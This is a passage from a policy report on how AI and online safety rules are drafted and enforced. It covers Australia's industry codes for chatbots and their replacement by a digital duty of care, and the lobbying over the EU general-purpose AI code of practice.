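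If the risk is high, the company must check ages and restrict access "where technically feasible and reasonably practicable", and must keep testing whether the checks work. If the risk is moderate, the company can instead prevent the service from generating the material, provided it tests its models regularly and promptly fixes the problems it finds. If the risk is low, none of the code's 18 measures on generated material applies. A service built mainly to generate one of these kinds of material automatically counts as high risk for that kind.

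The company's own assessment therefore determines most of its obligations. The company must write down a method, use qualified people and record its reasons. eSafety can request a report that includes the assessment, but the first report cannot be due before March 2027, a year after the code took effect.

A company can also leave this part of the code if its controls make the risk "immaterial". That rewards safe design, but the company is the first to judge whether its controls are good enough.

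The code places lighter duties on companies that supply models to others. A service that provides pre-trained AI models for business customers to build into their own products counts as an enterprise service, which the code treats as low risk without an assessment. A platform that lets users upload and share models must tell its customers to obey Australian content law and act on breaches, and its existing contract terms may be enough. These rules suit a code about what children see, but for frontier AI, where a dangerous capability may come from the underlying model, they would leave the developer with the lightest duties.

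The duty to keep eSafety informed is also limited. Companies with high- or moderate-tier services must tell eSafety about significant changes likely to have a material effect on the risk to children, but they can wait until their annual report and need not disclose anything confidential. The code's guidance suggests companies "ideally" report changes that raise the risk before announcing them publicly. A frontier AI regulator would often need confidential information most, and would need it before release.

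#### The messaging code

The effect of the Commissioner's pressure is clearest in eSafety's *Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code* (2025). In June 2025 she objected that the chatbot measures did not cover chatbots inside messaging services or social media. The registered text covers both.

The drafters appear to have done this by carrying over rules from the websites code. The choice for moderate-risk chatbot features is worded almost identically in both codes. The messaging code otherwise gives a service one risk rating for all harmful material, but a chatbot feature gets a separate rating for each kind, as in the websites code.

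The extension has gaps because it excludes telephone text-message services and lets companies assess a risk after creating it. A company that changes its service so that it needs a new risk assessment must carry one out as soon as practicable, and within six months of the change. A messaging app could therefore launch a companion chatbot first and assess it later. The code is stricter about chatbots already rated high risk, requiring companies to consider safeguards before any change likely to increase the risk significantly.

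#### Defaults and age checks

The Commissioner had more mixed success on default protections. Under the search engine code, account holders under 18 get the strictest safety settings automatically. People who are not logged in do not face age checks, but search engines must blur pornography and violent images for them by default. Under the equipment code, the makers of phone and tablet operating systems must offer child accounts with safety tools, but somebody has to create the account. On other devices, users have to switch the tools on. This left parents with some of the burden she had criticised.

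The July 2024 position paper had suggested that companies use age checks in proportion to risk. Measured against that moderate demand, the Commissioner obtained most of what she asked for. Industry still kept a large say in what would count as compliance. Its list of suitable methods includes facial age estimation and photo identification, but also a parent's confirmation of a child's age. Companies must consider how accurate and reliable a method is, and eSafety planned guidance on how to apply the codes.

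eSafety's reasons for registering the codes were also modest. The Commissioner considered that they provided "adequate improvements" in safety measures, so that children would be better protected. That compares the codes with the existing position, not with what she would have written herself.

### What the threat of a standard obtained

In June 2025 Inman Grant warned that she would "move to developing mandatory standards" if the remaining codes did not satisfy her, according to eSafety. She had done so in the first round, so the associations had reason to believe her. Within two weeks they returned final drafts that included the chatbot measures she wanted.

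The warning was probably not decisive, because industry had indicated the week before that it would make some of the changes. But a standard had been possible throughout, and months of feedback without a final deadline had achieved less than the weeks after April. Public concern may also have helped. Inman Grant cited school nurses' reports that children as young as 10 were spending up to five hours a day with chatbots, sometimes in sexualised conversations. She called the reports anecdotal, but no company would have wanted to argue publicly against acting on them.

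The associations described the result as cooperation. In *Australia's digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025), Jennifer Duxbury of DIGI said the codes showed "what can be achieved when industry and government work together". The process resembles the approach Ayres and Braithwaite describe, in which a regulator negotiates but keeps a harsher option ready.

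Carrying out the threat would have had drawbacks for the regulator too. In the first round, the standards took effect almost 19 months after the Commissioner refused the two drafts. At that pace, a refusal in September 2025 would have meant standards taking effect in about April 2027, more than a year after the codes did in March 2026. Parliament could also have disallowed the standards. The Commissioner therefore had good reason to accept a code somewhat weaker than she wanted, and the associations could estimate how much weakness she would tolerate.

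A regulator could strengthen its position by preparing a draft standard while industry writes its code. It could then replace a poor code quickly, and the public could compare the two texts. This would take staff time, and a regulator with a finished draft might stop listening to good objections from companies.

### Reset.Tech's comparison of drafts

Reset.Tech Australia, a campaign group that wants regulators to write the rules for technology companies, compared industry's draft codes with rules that regulators and legislators had written elsewhere. In *How outdated approaches to regulation harm children and young people*, it concluded that co-regulation leads to weaker protection and gave three examples.

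The Australian draft would have protected young people less than codes written by regulators elsewhere, most clearly in privacy settings. The regulators' codes required the strongest privacy settings on young people's accounts until the age of 18, while the Australian draft required them only until 16. The draft would also have let companies collect children's precise location, whereas the regulators' codes prevented companies from collecting location data they did not need.

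Only two of the group's three examples support its conclusion that industry drafting produces weaker rules. As published, the third example, on child sexual abuse, is that reporting requirements "could be higher in the industry-drafted Code" than in British legislation, which would make the industry's text stricter. This may be a mistake, or a real exception that the group did not explain.

Those two examples are still useful evidence of what an industry proposes when it drafts its own rules. They are weaker evidence of the rules companies eventually had to follow, because Reset.Tech studied drafts and the Commissioner demanded changes before registering codes. The group also chose the examples while campaigning against co-regulation, so they may not be typical.

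The age-restricted codes allow a partial check of the group's complaints. Industry's final search engine code protects account holders up to 18, not just up to 16, but it covers harmful search results rather than the privacy of social media accounts. On personal data, the 2025 codes mainly require companies to obey existing privacy law and to consider whether an age check is proportionate. They do not address the group's complaint about location data.

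### Ofcom's codes as a comparison

In Britain, the regulator, Ofcom, writes the codes itself. Its draft codes for protecting children, published in May 2024, contained around 40 measures for search engines and services that carry users' content, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes draft children’s code under Online Safety Act 2023* (2024).

Britain's rule on age checks is stronger and came sooner. It requires "highly effective" methods, while the equivalent Australian rule for social media, which took effect in March 2026, requires "appropriate" ones. The Australian codes cover a wider range of companies, because they include app stores, device makers and internet service providers. That difference reflects the two statutes more than the choice of drafter, since the Australian Act required rules for all eight sections of the industry.

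A regulator can be accused of retreating even when industry never controls the text. 5Rights, a children's rights group, spent a year sending the UK regulator Ofcom evidence of gaps in its drafts on illegal content. The group then said in *Holes not fixed* that the final version left the gaps open and had been "watered down" in key areas. 5Rights wants stricter rules, and its complaint does not show that companies caused the changes.

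Ofcom's codes are a safe harbour, meaning that a company that follows them satisfies the law. This makes gaps in the codes more serious, because such a company has little legal reason to do more, even if it knows of a danger the codes miss. For example, Ofcom promised to consult on applying certain measures to small services that carry a single type of risk. Until it added those measures, such a service could follow the code in full without taking them. A safe harbour also helps companies know what the law expects, so small ones need not pay lawyers to find out.

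Ofcom has responded to its critics by adding measures in stages. In June 2025 it proposed further safety measures to strengthen the codes, and it has since published its decisions, according to Ofcom's *Online Safety*. According to DSIT's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* (2026), draft amendments to the codes on illegal content and on protecting children reached the responsible minister on 12 June 2026. That was almost a year after the consultation opened, and Parliament still had to consider them. A regulator that writes its own codes can fix weaknesses without waiting for industry to propose a new text, but AI companies may still release several new models before it finishes.

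## Compliance with Australia's codes and Parliament's decision to replace them

The rules on AI chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026, and on 25 November Parliament passed the law that will end them. There is little evidence of how companies responded in those eight and a half months, and the most detailed count dates from just before the rules began.

### Readiness before the chatbot deadline

A week before the deadline, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products. It asked each one for restricted content and about its moderation policies, read its terms of service and other public statements, and collected statements from the companies, according to iTnews, which published the results.

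| What Reuters found | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks rolled out or announced | 9 | 18% |
| Content filters for all users, or plans to block all Australians | 11 | 22% |
| No apparent steps | 30 | 60% |

Products could meet the rules with either age checks or a filter for everyone, so 20 of the 50 were on course to comply. Those 20 included most of the large chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, had stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s.

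Companion chatbots did much worse. Three-quarters had no working or planned filter or age check, and one-sixth did not publish the email address that the rules also require for reporting suspected breaches. Several companies told Reuters they planned to comply but did not explain how. HammerAI said it would initially block its services in Australia, which protects children but also shuts out adults.

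These figures probably understate how many people the rules protected. Reuters counted products rather than users, and a few large assistants have far more users than most companion apps. A product with no visible safeguards would also not necessarily break the rules, because its provider may have rated the risk to children as low, and Reuters could not see those ratings. However, an announced age check may arrive late or work badly, so the count of 20 may be too high.

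The pattern somewhat supports the claim that companies comply more readily with rules their industry wrote. Google and Meta had input into the drafting through DIGI, while many companion chatbot companies seem to have been much less involved. Jennifer Duxbury of DIGI, who led the drafting of the AI rules, told Reuters that eSafety was trying to notify chatbot services about them. Some services may therefore not have known the rules existed. But large companies also have more lawyers and more to lose from bad publicity, so they might have complied just as readily with rules written by eSafety.

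Large companies did not always comply either. Reuters reported that Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had no age checks or text filters. xAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. This exception matters for frontier AI because a regulator would supervise only a few developers, and one that did not comply could account for much of the risk.

The four companion chatbot companies that eSafety questioned may have answered before the codes took effect, so their answers are better evidence of why eSafety wanted rules than of whether companies followed them.

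### Enforcement

eSafety can respond to breaches of the Online Safety Act with a formal warning, an infringement notice, or a request to a court for an injunction or a penalty, according to a 2025 committee report by the Parliament of Australia.

Many chatbot companies are small and based abroad, so an Australian fine may not worry them much. eSafety therefore said before the deadline that it might act through "gatekeeper services", the app stores and search engines that lead users to a chatbot. Apple and Google are easier to reach because they have large businesses in Australia and must follow codes of their own. But under this approach eSafety would depend on two companies it supervises to enforce its rules against others. Apple had said on its website that it would use "reasonable methods" to stop minors downloading adult apps, without naming the methods, and Google declined to comment.

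An earlier warning worked without a fine. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services, which use AI to turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, had featured in cases involving Australian school students. The company later withdrew the services from Australia. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend this kind of early escalation. But a website operator loses little by leaving one small market, so the case does not show whether eSafety would penalise a company that Australians rely on and that intends to stay. The warning also concerned child sexual abuse material, which on these services was covered by a standard that eSafety wrote itself, so the case is not evidence about enforcing codes written by industry.

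The timetable of the age-restricted codes also slows enforcement. Until the first compliance reports fall due in 2027, eSafety has to rely mainly on complaints, its own tests and information it demands from companies. Few penalties in the first months would therefore be weak evidence that eSafety defers to industry. Stronger evidence would be eSafety continuing to negotiate with a company that had ignored a warning.

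### The case for letting the regulator write the rules

Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of Australia's competition regulator, led an independent review of the Online Safety Act and delivered her report in October 2024, before eSafety had registered any of the age-restricted codes. She recommended that the regulator, not industry, should "hold the pen". She argued that this would be faster, reduce the drafting burden and allow more parliamentary scrutiny of the rules.

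The history of the codes partly supports her on speed. In the first round, the public waited for industry's attempt and then for the regulator's. A regulator that could start immediately would avoid the first wait, but it would not necessarily be quick. The UK Parliament gave Ofcom more time to submit its first drafts than Australia's entire second round took.

The number of drafts and objections in the second round makes the burden easier to see. If the regulator wrote a single draft and consulted on it once, there would be less repetition. This would also move the work from industry to an agency with fewer people.

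Rickard's wider proposals would have helped with that. The Alannah & Madeline Foundation, a children's charity, reported that her review recommended replacing the single Commissioner with a commission of up to nine members and charging the technology industry for the cost of regulation. If the law fixes the levy, no company can withdraw its money after an unwelcome decision, which reduces the risk of capture that comes with companies funding their regulator. The companies could still lobby the government to keep the total low. A larger commission might be harder to win over than one official, but it could take longer to decide.

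Her argument about scrutiny relies on the fact that Parliament cannot disallow an industry code. If the regulator wrote all the rules in a form Parliament could disallow, elected politicians could reject weak rules, but also strong ones after lobbying of the kind Stigler described.

### From the review to the repeal

The government released its response to the review on 14 April 2026, according to *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), its paper setting out its approach to the new law. It chose to build the system around a duty of care, a general legal obligation on companies to protect their users, which Rickard had also favoured. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* reports her view that such a duty would bring Australia closer to the main overseas systems and so cut costs for companies that operate internationally. She wanted the demands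 on each service to depend on its number of users and level of risk.

At first, the government seemed to plan a gradual change. Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* reported that existing codes and standards would become part of the duty during a one-year transition, while companies prepared to follow new guidance.

Schedule 3 of the Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), dated 8 September, would go further by repealing the whole division of the Act on industry codes and standards and the provisions for enforcing them. The draft would carry over some existing arrangements, such as officials' authorisations and the regulator's agreements and guidelines, but its transitional provisions do not save the codes. Their content could survive only if someone wrote it into new rules or guidance.

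The draft Bill would start the duty and repeal the codes on the same day, a year after Royal Assent (the formal step that makes a bill law), leaving no gap between them. Under Australia's general law on repeals, companies would normally remain liable for breaches while the codes were in force. Money a company spends on age checks now is also unlikely to be wasted, since the duty would also protect children.

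The government gave the public two weeks, until 22 September, to comment on the draft, according to the law firm Mallesons' summary, *Digital duty of care* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the Bill in October by 96 votes to 38. On 25 November the Senate passed an amended version by 36 to 23, and the House accepted it the same day by 97 to 43, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. The governing Labor party relied on the Greens' support in the Senate, and the opposition Coalition voted against the Bill. The Coalition's leaders raised concerns about free speech and vague definitions, not about the loss of industry codes.

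Parliament took 11 weeks to turn a draft into law, much less time than either round of codes took. The comparison overstates how much faster legislation is, because a general duty contains less detail than a code and will not bind companies for a year.

### What replaces the codes

The new law requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from content, conduct and the features of their platforms. Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, reports that the law covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps, and that it replaces the codes, the standards and the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a non-binding government statement of what services should do.

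| | Industry codes | Digital Duty of Care |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Illegal and age-restricted material | Foreseeable harm from content, conduct and platform features |
| Risk assessments | The company makes its own, and eSafety can ask for a report | Platforms submit them to the regulator at least once a year |
| Changes that raise the risk | Under the websites code, companies can wait until the annual report | Platforms notify the regulator before a significant change |
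| Maximum penalty | A$49.5 million, for defying a direction to comply | 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater |
| Who can take a company to court | eSafety | eSafety and users |

The percentage penalty exceeds A$109 million for companies with turnover above about A$2.2 billion. For the largest platforms, it could reach tens of billions of dollars, according to Daily Maverick. The codes' maximum was small for such companies, but a higher maximum deters them only if they expect the regulator to seek larger penalties and the courts to impose them.

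Advance notice of risky changes fixes one of the weakest parts of the industry text. The Australian duty still falls short of what a frontier AI regulator would need, because it covers online harm to users and the public and does not require tests for dangerous capabilities.

The law also gives third parties a bigger role in enforcement. The Greens made their support conditional on a "private right of action", which lets users sue a platform for breaching the duty, individually or as a group. The Australian Government's September draft would let approved researchers at Australian universities use fake accounts to study online services. They could also demand data from companies under rules the government would write later, and companies could charge them no more than the reasonable cost of providing it.

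These measures resemble the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed as a remedy for capture. If eSafety grew too close to a company, users could still sue the company and researchers could still publish evidence against it. The resemblance is incomplete, because researchers must apply to eSafety for approval and the law does not include campaign groups in negotiations between the regulator and a company. Lawsuits may also be difficult to win. Aashish Srivastava, a business law lecturer at Monash University, told Information Age that the law's practical effect will depend on how it defines breach, causation, recoverable harm and the available remedies.

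It is less clear who will write the detailed rules. Rickard wanted the regulator to have the power to write binding codes of its own. Reports of the law's passage in Daily Maverick, Information Age and Biometric Update do not mention this power, but they are short, so Parliament may still have granted it. Detail could also come from eSafety's guidance or from the Communications Minister, who, as Mallesons explained, can direct companies to offer tools that give users more control over what they see. Industry has lost its formal role in drafting the rules, but an independent regulator may not have taken it over. If ministers set the details of the duty, companies will have reason to lobby the minister, who has to win elections, instead of eSafety.

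### Industry's objections

Companies objected mainly to the discretion the Bill gives officials. Biometric Update's *Big Tech says Australia’s Duty of Care Bill gives regulators too much* reported on submissions that Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok made to the Senate inquiry. Google supported a duty of care in principle but wanted a complete list of material considered harmful to children, an explicit exemption for low-risk business services, and limits on the minister's power to dictate how services work. Meta said that adding requirements through ministerial decisions would reduce oversight and transparency. TikTok did not believe the Bill would achieve its aims.

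The demand for precision has some merit, and the industry's lengthy codes had met it. But companies also benefit from exhaustive lists, since anything not listed is allowed. Meta's complaint about oversight also applies to the old codes, because Parliament could not disallow them.

Google also warned that the law could lead to intrusive monitoring of private messages and file storage. DIGI said the process had been rushed and that the regulator's power to use fake accounts raised serious privacy issues. Some industry groups expected platforms to remove lawful material to avoid fines. Inman Grant rejected this last objection, saying she had seen no sign of companies over-censoring in the past two years, according to Biometric Update's *Australia gets conflicting feedback on Digital Duty of Care*. Her observation covers a period of smaller fines and no private lawsuits, so it is limited evidence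 of how companies will behave under the new law.

The outcome fits Stigler's theory poorly. Four of the world's largest platforms objected and the US ambassador said the law would disproportionately affect American companies, but Parliament raised the maximum fine. Google welcomed changes the government had made to the draft, so companies won something, but they lost on the main question. The dispute was public, and large majorities supported stricter rules. In a September survey of 1,042 people by the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigned for the law, 93% wanted a legal requirement for platforms to provide a safe online environment. Industry may do better with the technical rules that follow, because fewer voters will be watching.

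### Why Parliament replaced the codes

Some evidence supports reading the repeal as a failure of co-regulation, though it is not conclusive. Rickard's recommendation was a direct criticism of industry drafting, and Australia had already begun moving away from industry codes in telecoms. Many participants in the Senate's 2025 inquiry also doubted the codes, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*.

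But Parliament also ended the standards that eSafety had written itself. If Parliament had objected only to industry writing the rules, it could have kept those standards and let eSafety write more. Its larger complaint seems to have been that rules about particular kinds of material were too narrow. The codes came from a part of the Act that deals with illegal and age-restricted content, so even well-drafted codes could have done little about feeds designed to keep people scrolling, which were central to the case for the new law.

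The timing also suggests that Parliament was not reacting to how the chatbot rules performed. Rickard finished her review about 16 months before the rules took effect, and the government committed to a digital duty of care before anyone could know whether chatbot companies would obey the codes. When eSafety promoted the age-restricted codes, Inman Grant was already saying that the duty would strengthen protections further.

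Australia's experience therefore supports a narrower criticism of co-regulation. Industry codes were slow to arrive, left companies to judge much of their own risk, and could not cover subjects outside the statute. Only the reliance on self-assessment clearly resulted from industry drafting, and a regulator might have relied on it too. The new law also uses self-assessment, although it requires companies to submit their assessments every year.

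A lack of money could undermine either system. A general duty will probably demand more of eSafety's staff than a code, because they will have to decide which steps are reasonable for each service. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, warned that a year was not long to find enough people who can test companies' safety claims. The society represents such people and so has an interest in the demand for them, but frontier AI oversight faces the same shortage.

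When the new duty begins in late 2027, the first codes on illegal content will have been in force for nearly four years and the chatbot rules for about 20 months. The illegal content codes therefore offer a longer test, but eSafety can still learn from the chatbot rules. The first compliance reports could arrive about eight months before the repeal, and a second count of the 50 products that Reuters examined would show how many of the 30 with no apparent safeguards had added them, left Australia or ignored the rules.

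## Rules for frontier AI written with industry: the EU code and two American arrangements

Thirteen outside experts, rather than the industry or the regulator, wrote the EU code for general-purpose AI after taking comments from companies, campaigners and academics. That puts it between the Australian codes and Ofcom's. Companies could still try to persuade the experts, and they had a form of leverage that Australian companies lacked, because each could decide whether to sign.

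### The code's place in the AI Act

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and help with the drafting of codes of practice for general-purpose AI models. The office may invite model providers to take part. Campaign groups, academics and other companies may support the work, but the article does not make them authors. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then judge whether the code is adequate, and they found it adequate in August 2025. The Commission may also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that gives the code general validity across the EU.

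The Act would also have let the Commission write common rules itself if the code had not been ready by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office had found it inadequate. The Australian regulator can similarly replace a poor industry code with a standard.

Under Article 53, a provider may rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. A provider that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show that its own method of meeting them is adequate. Signing gives less protection than Ofcom's safe harbour gives companies in Britain. In the preamble to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories accept that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory broke the Act.

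The code is also temporary. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes it as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies develop technical standards. The process for writing European AI standards may be less open than the one that produced the code. According to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*, a civil society organisation complained that the two standards bodies working on AI for the Commission do not have to disclose who writes the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings. The organisation also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry.

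### Independent chairs instead of an industry association

The AI Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on modern neural networks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The third draft lists independence, "including absence of financial interests", among the criteria for choosing them. One working group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for the most capable models.

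The chairs began with a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. They published a first draft in November 2024, which drew 354 responses, and a second in December, which drew 336. The third draft followed on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July. For each draft, participants could attend working group meetings and send written comments, and the chairs then decided what to change.

In the EU, unlike in Australia, outside experts wrote the first draft and industry objected to it. Whoever writes the first draft sets the starting point, and everyone else has to argue for changes. An industry association would probably not have proposed a duty to let outsiders test its members' models. The chairs included one, so companies had to argue against it.

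The chairs still had to consider whether companies would accept the code, as anyone drafting a voluntary code does. The Commission would have been embarrassed if no large developer had signed, and the companies knew this. One campaigner who took part said the drafters wanted to concede just enough to get the companies to sign, though that is a guess about the chairs' motives.

### The dispute over access

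At the end of April 2025, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, the Brussels-based Corporate Europe Observatory and the German LobbyControl, published an investigation into the drafting of the EU code. They interviewed participants, some anonymously, and obtained confidential papers in which companies set out their demands. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process and used them to weaken the code.

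Model providers' main advantage was a series of workshops where they met the chairs without the other participants. The reported list of invitees had just over 30 companies, 15 of them American, out of nearly 400 approved organisations. The rest met the chairs in working groups and crowded plenary sessions. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, and the AI Office usually took the ten with the most votes. Participants said that they could not unmute themselves or post comments during meetings, and that the AI Office sometimes avoided controversial questions. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said that campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

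The European Commission's calendar points to another advantage for providers. In January and March 2025, their workshops took place a week after the working group meetings, so they could answer points that others had raised. Campaigners could not easily answer the providers because, according to the investigation's sources, the AI Office did not circulate the workshop minutes as it had promised.

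Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". His statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, which says that providers attended dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary. The Commission's reason for the workshops was that the code was mainly addressed to providers. This is a reasonable argument for consulting them separately, but it does not justify withholding the minutes.

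The companies thought they were the ones at a disadvantage. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but a company with a seat in a small workshop can explain its objections in more detail than a campaigner with one question in an online queue. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, suggested that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

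The chairs described the process more favourably. In the third draft, published before the investigation, they wrote that they were trying to make the work as transparent and accessible as possible and that feedback had led to substantial changes. They acknowledged only that they needed more time for consultation.

The dispute over access grew in the last weeks. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) claimed in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had met bilaterally with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, so he may have been well informed. But the article is an opinion piece urging the Commission to resist the companies, and it is weaker evidence than the workshops, which the Commission itself announced.

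### What happened to the safety provisions

Unequal access would matter less if it had not changed the text. Four provisions on the most capable models show different outcomes.

| Provision | First and second drafts | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | A systemic risk that providers had to assess | Optional in most cases | Not among the four named risks |
| Outside assessment of models | Included | Required before release, unless the model counted as safe enough | Required, with two exceptions |
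| Performance indicators | Included | Dropped | Absent |
| Reports to the AI Office | Included | Kept, and tightened according to the chairs | Kept, with fixed deadlines for serious incidents |

#### The list of risks

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so the code's list of these risks determines much of what a company has to test. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, the automation of AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The final text lists four, because it drops discrimination and treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk rather than a risk in its own right.

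The evidence that companies influenced the change on discrimination is unusually good. The second draft divided risks into those that providers had to address and those they could merely consider. Google and Microsoft then sent papers to EU member states asking, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional group. The third draft made that change, so a provider now had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

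The change also had a legal reason. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and a much weaker system can discriminate on a large scale, for example when it screens benefit claims. The chairs wrote that the Act had been their main guide on questions of scope. They may have accepted the companies' argument because it was correct or because it was convenient, and the sequence of drafts fits both explanations.

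One way to tell them apart is to check whether the drafters also followed the Act where it required more of companies. The code's treatment of energy use suggests that they did not always do so. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information about the energy their models consume, including during development. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seemed to exempt providers from this in some circumstances, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Commission held that it could judge the code only as a whole and could not amend it.

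Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* dates the start of the inquiry to 19 February 2026. The Ombudswoman closed it on 8 October, only encouraging the Commission to meet the Act's objectives, judging by the title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). It is unclear who asked for the exemption, so the episode does not prove industry influence. But it does show a drawback of independent drafters, because if they leave a gap, the regulator has to accept the whole code, reject it, or wait for a revision.

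The rules still cover discrimination to some extent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began, the Commission's summary of the harms that providers of the most advanced models must address included threats to fundamental rights alongside the four named risks. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, though how much that requires depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets the code.

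#### Outside assessment

The code kept its requirement that outsiders assess models, although companies opposed it. The first draft called for independent experts to assess the most capable models. The third required an outside assessment before release, unless the provider could show that the model was safe enough without one. Under the final text, a provider may skip outside evaluators only if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any.

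There are good reasons for both exceptions. Retesting a minor update would waste the time of a small number of experts, and a company cannot hire evaluators if none are available. But the provider is the first to judge how similar the models are or how thorough its search was. A company could set unattractive terms for evaluators and then report that none were available, so the AI Office would have to examine the search as well as the result.

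The duty of outside evaluation survived the industry's opposition, which is evidence against Stigler's theory, but it is uncertain how strong that opposition was. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

The copyright rules did weaken between drafts. Early drafts would have required providers to check data sets they obtained from others, and Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information. It also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Companies therefore seem to have won most where they fought hardest, as Stigler would predict. This makes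 the safety rules less secure than they look, because companies may fight harder over outside testing once it delays an important release.

#### Indicators and reports

Earlier drafts attached key performance indicators to the commitments, which would have given the AI Office something measurable to check. The third draft dropped them, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final version. They said they had focused on simplifying the code and had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead. Companies had complained that the drafts were excessive, and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Those complaints were general, and the published excerpts from the lobbying papers contain no specific request to remove the indicators.

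Simplification was a plausible reason. Nobody yet knows which numbers best measure a model's safety, and a company can meet a poor indicator without reducing any danger. The third draft warned against the unnecessary use of "proxy terms or metrics". But without indicators, the AI Office depends more on the companies' written accounts and on its own ability to question them.

The final text keeps detailed reporting requirements. A signatory must give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time it releases the model, although it can briefly delay the full version in some cases. After a serious incident, it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines are much shorter than the yearly reporting interval in Australia's websites code. The public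 sees much less than the AI Office, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final text. The drop is a poor measure of whether the code became weaker, because the drafters merged several commitments and moved others, including the rules on outside evaluators, into appendices.

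The American government also put pressure on the Commission. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, which a Commission spokesperson confirmed, and Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris in February 2025 that European regulation could "kill" the technology. The Commission had made cutting regulation one of its own priorities, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, that the code would not create "any extra burden". Because the Commission already wanted lighter rules, it is difficult to say how much the lobbying changed.

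### The complaint about consultants

On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants the Commission had hired to support the AI Office during the drafting, not about the provider workshops (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The consultants were two consultancies, Wavestone from France and Intellera from Italy, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank.

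All three had ties to companies the code would cover. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The think tank's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The complaint focused on the two consultancies, which the campaigners said had a direct commercial interest in the rules.

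How serious these ties are depends on what work the consultants did. People who dealt with them said that they organised meetings, handled communications and collected questions. They would also review or summarise written comments that fed into the drafting. The chairs had hundreds of submissions to absorb, and a summary that gives some arguments more space than others can affect a rule without anyone intending it. Wavestone declined to say which tasks it had performed.

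Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought they were legal but possibly problematic democratically, and considered it important whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked them. The AI Office had looked for chairs with no financial interests, so it is fair to ask why the people supporting them could have clients in the industry.

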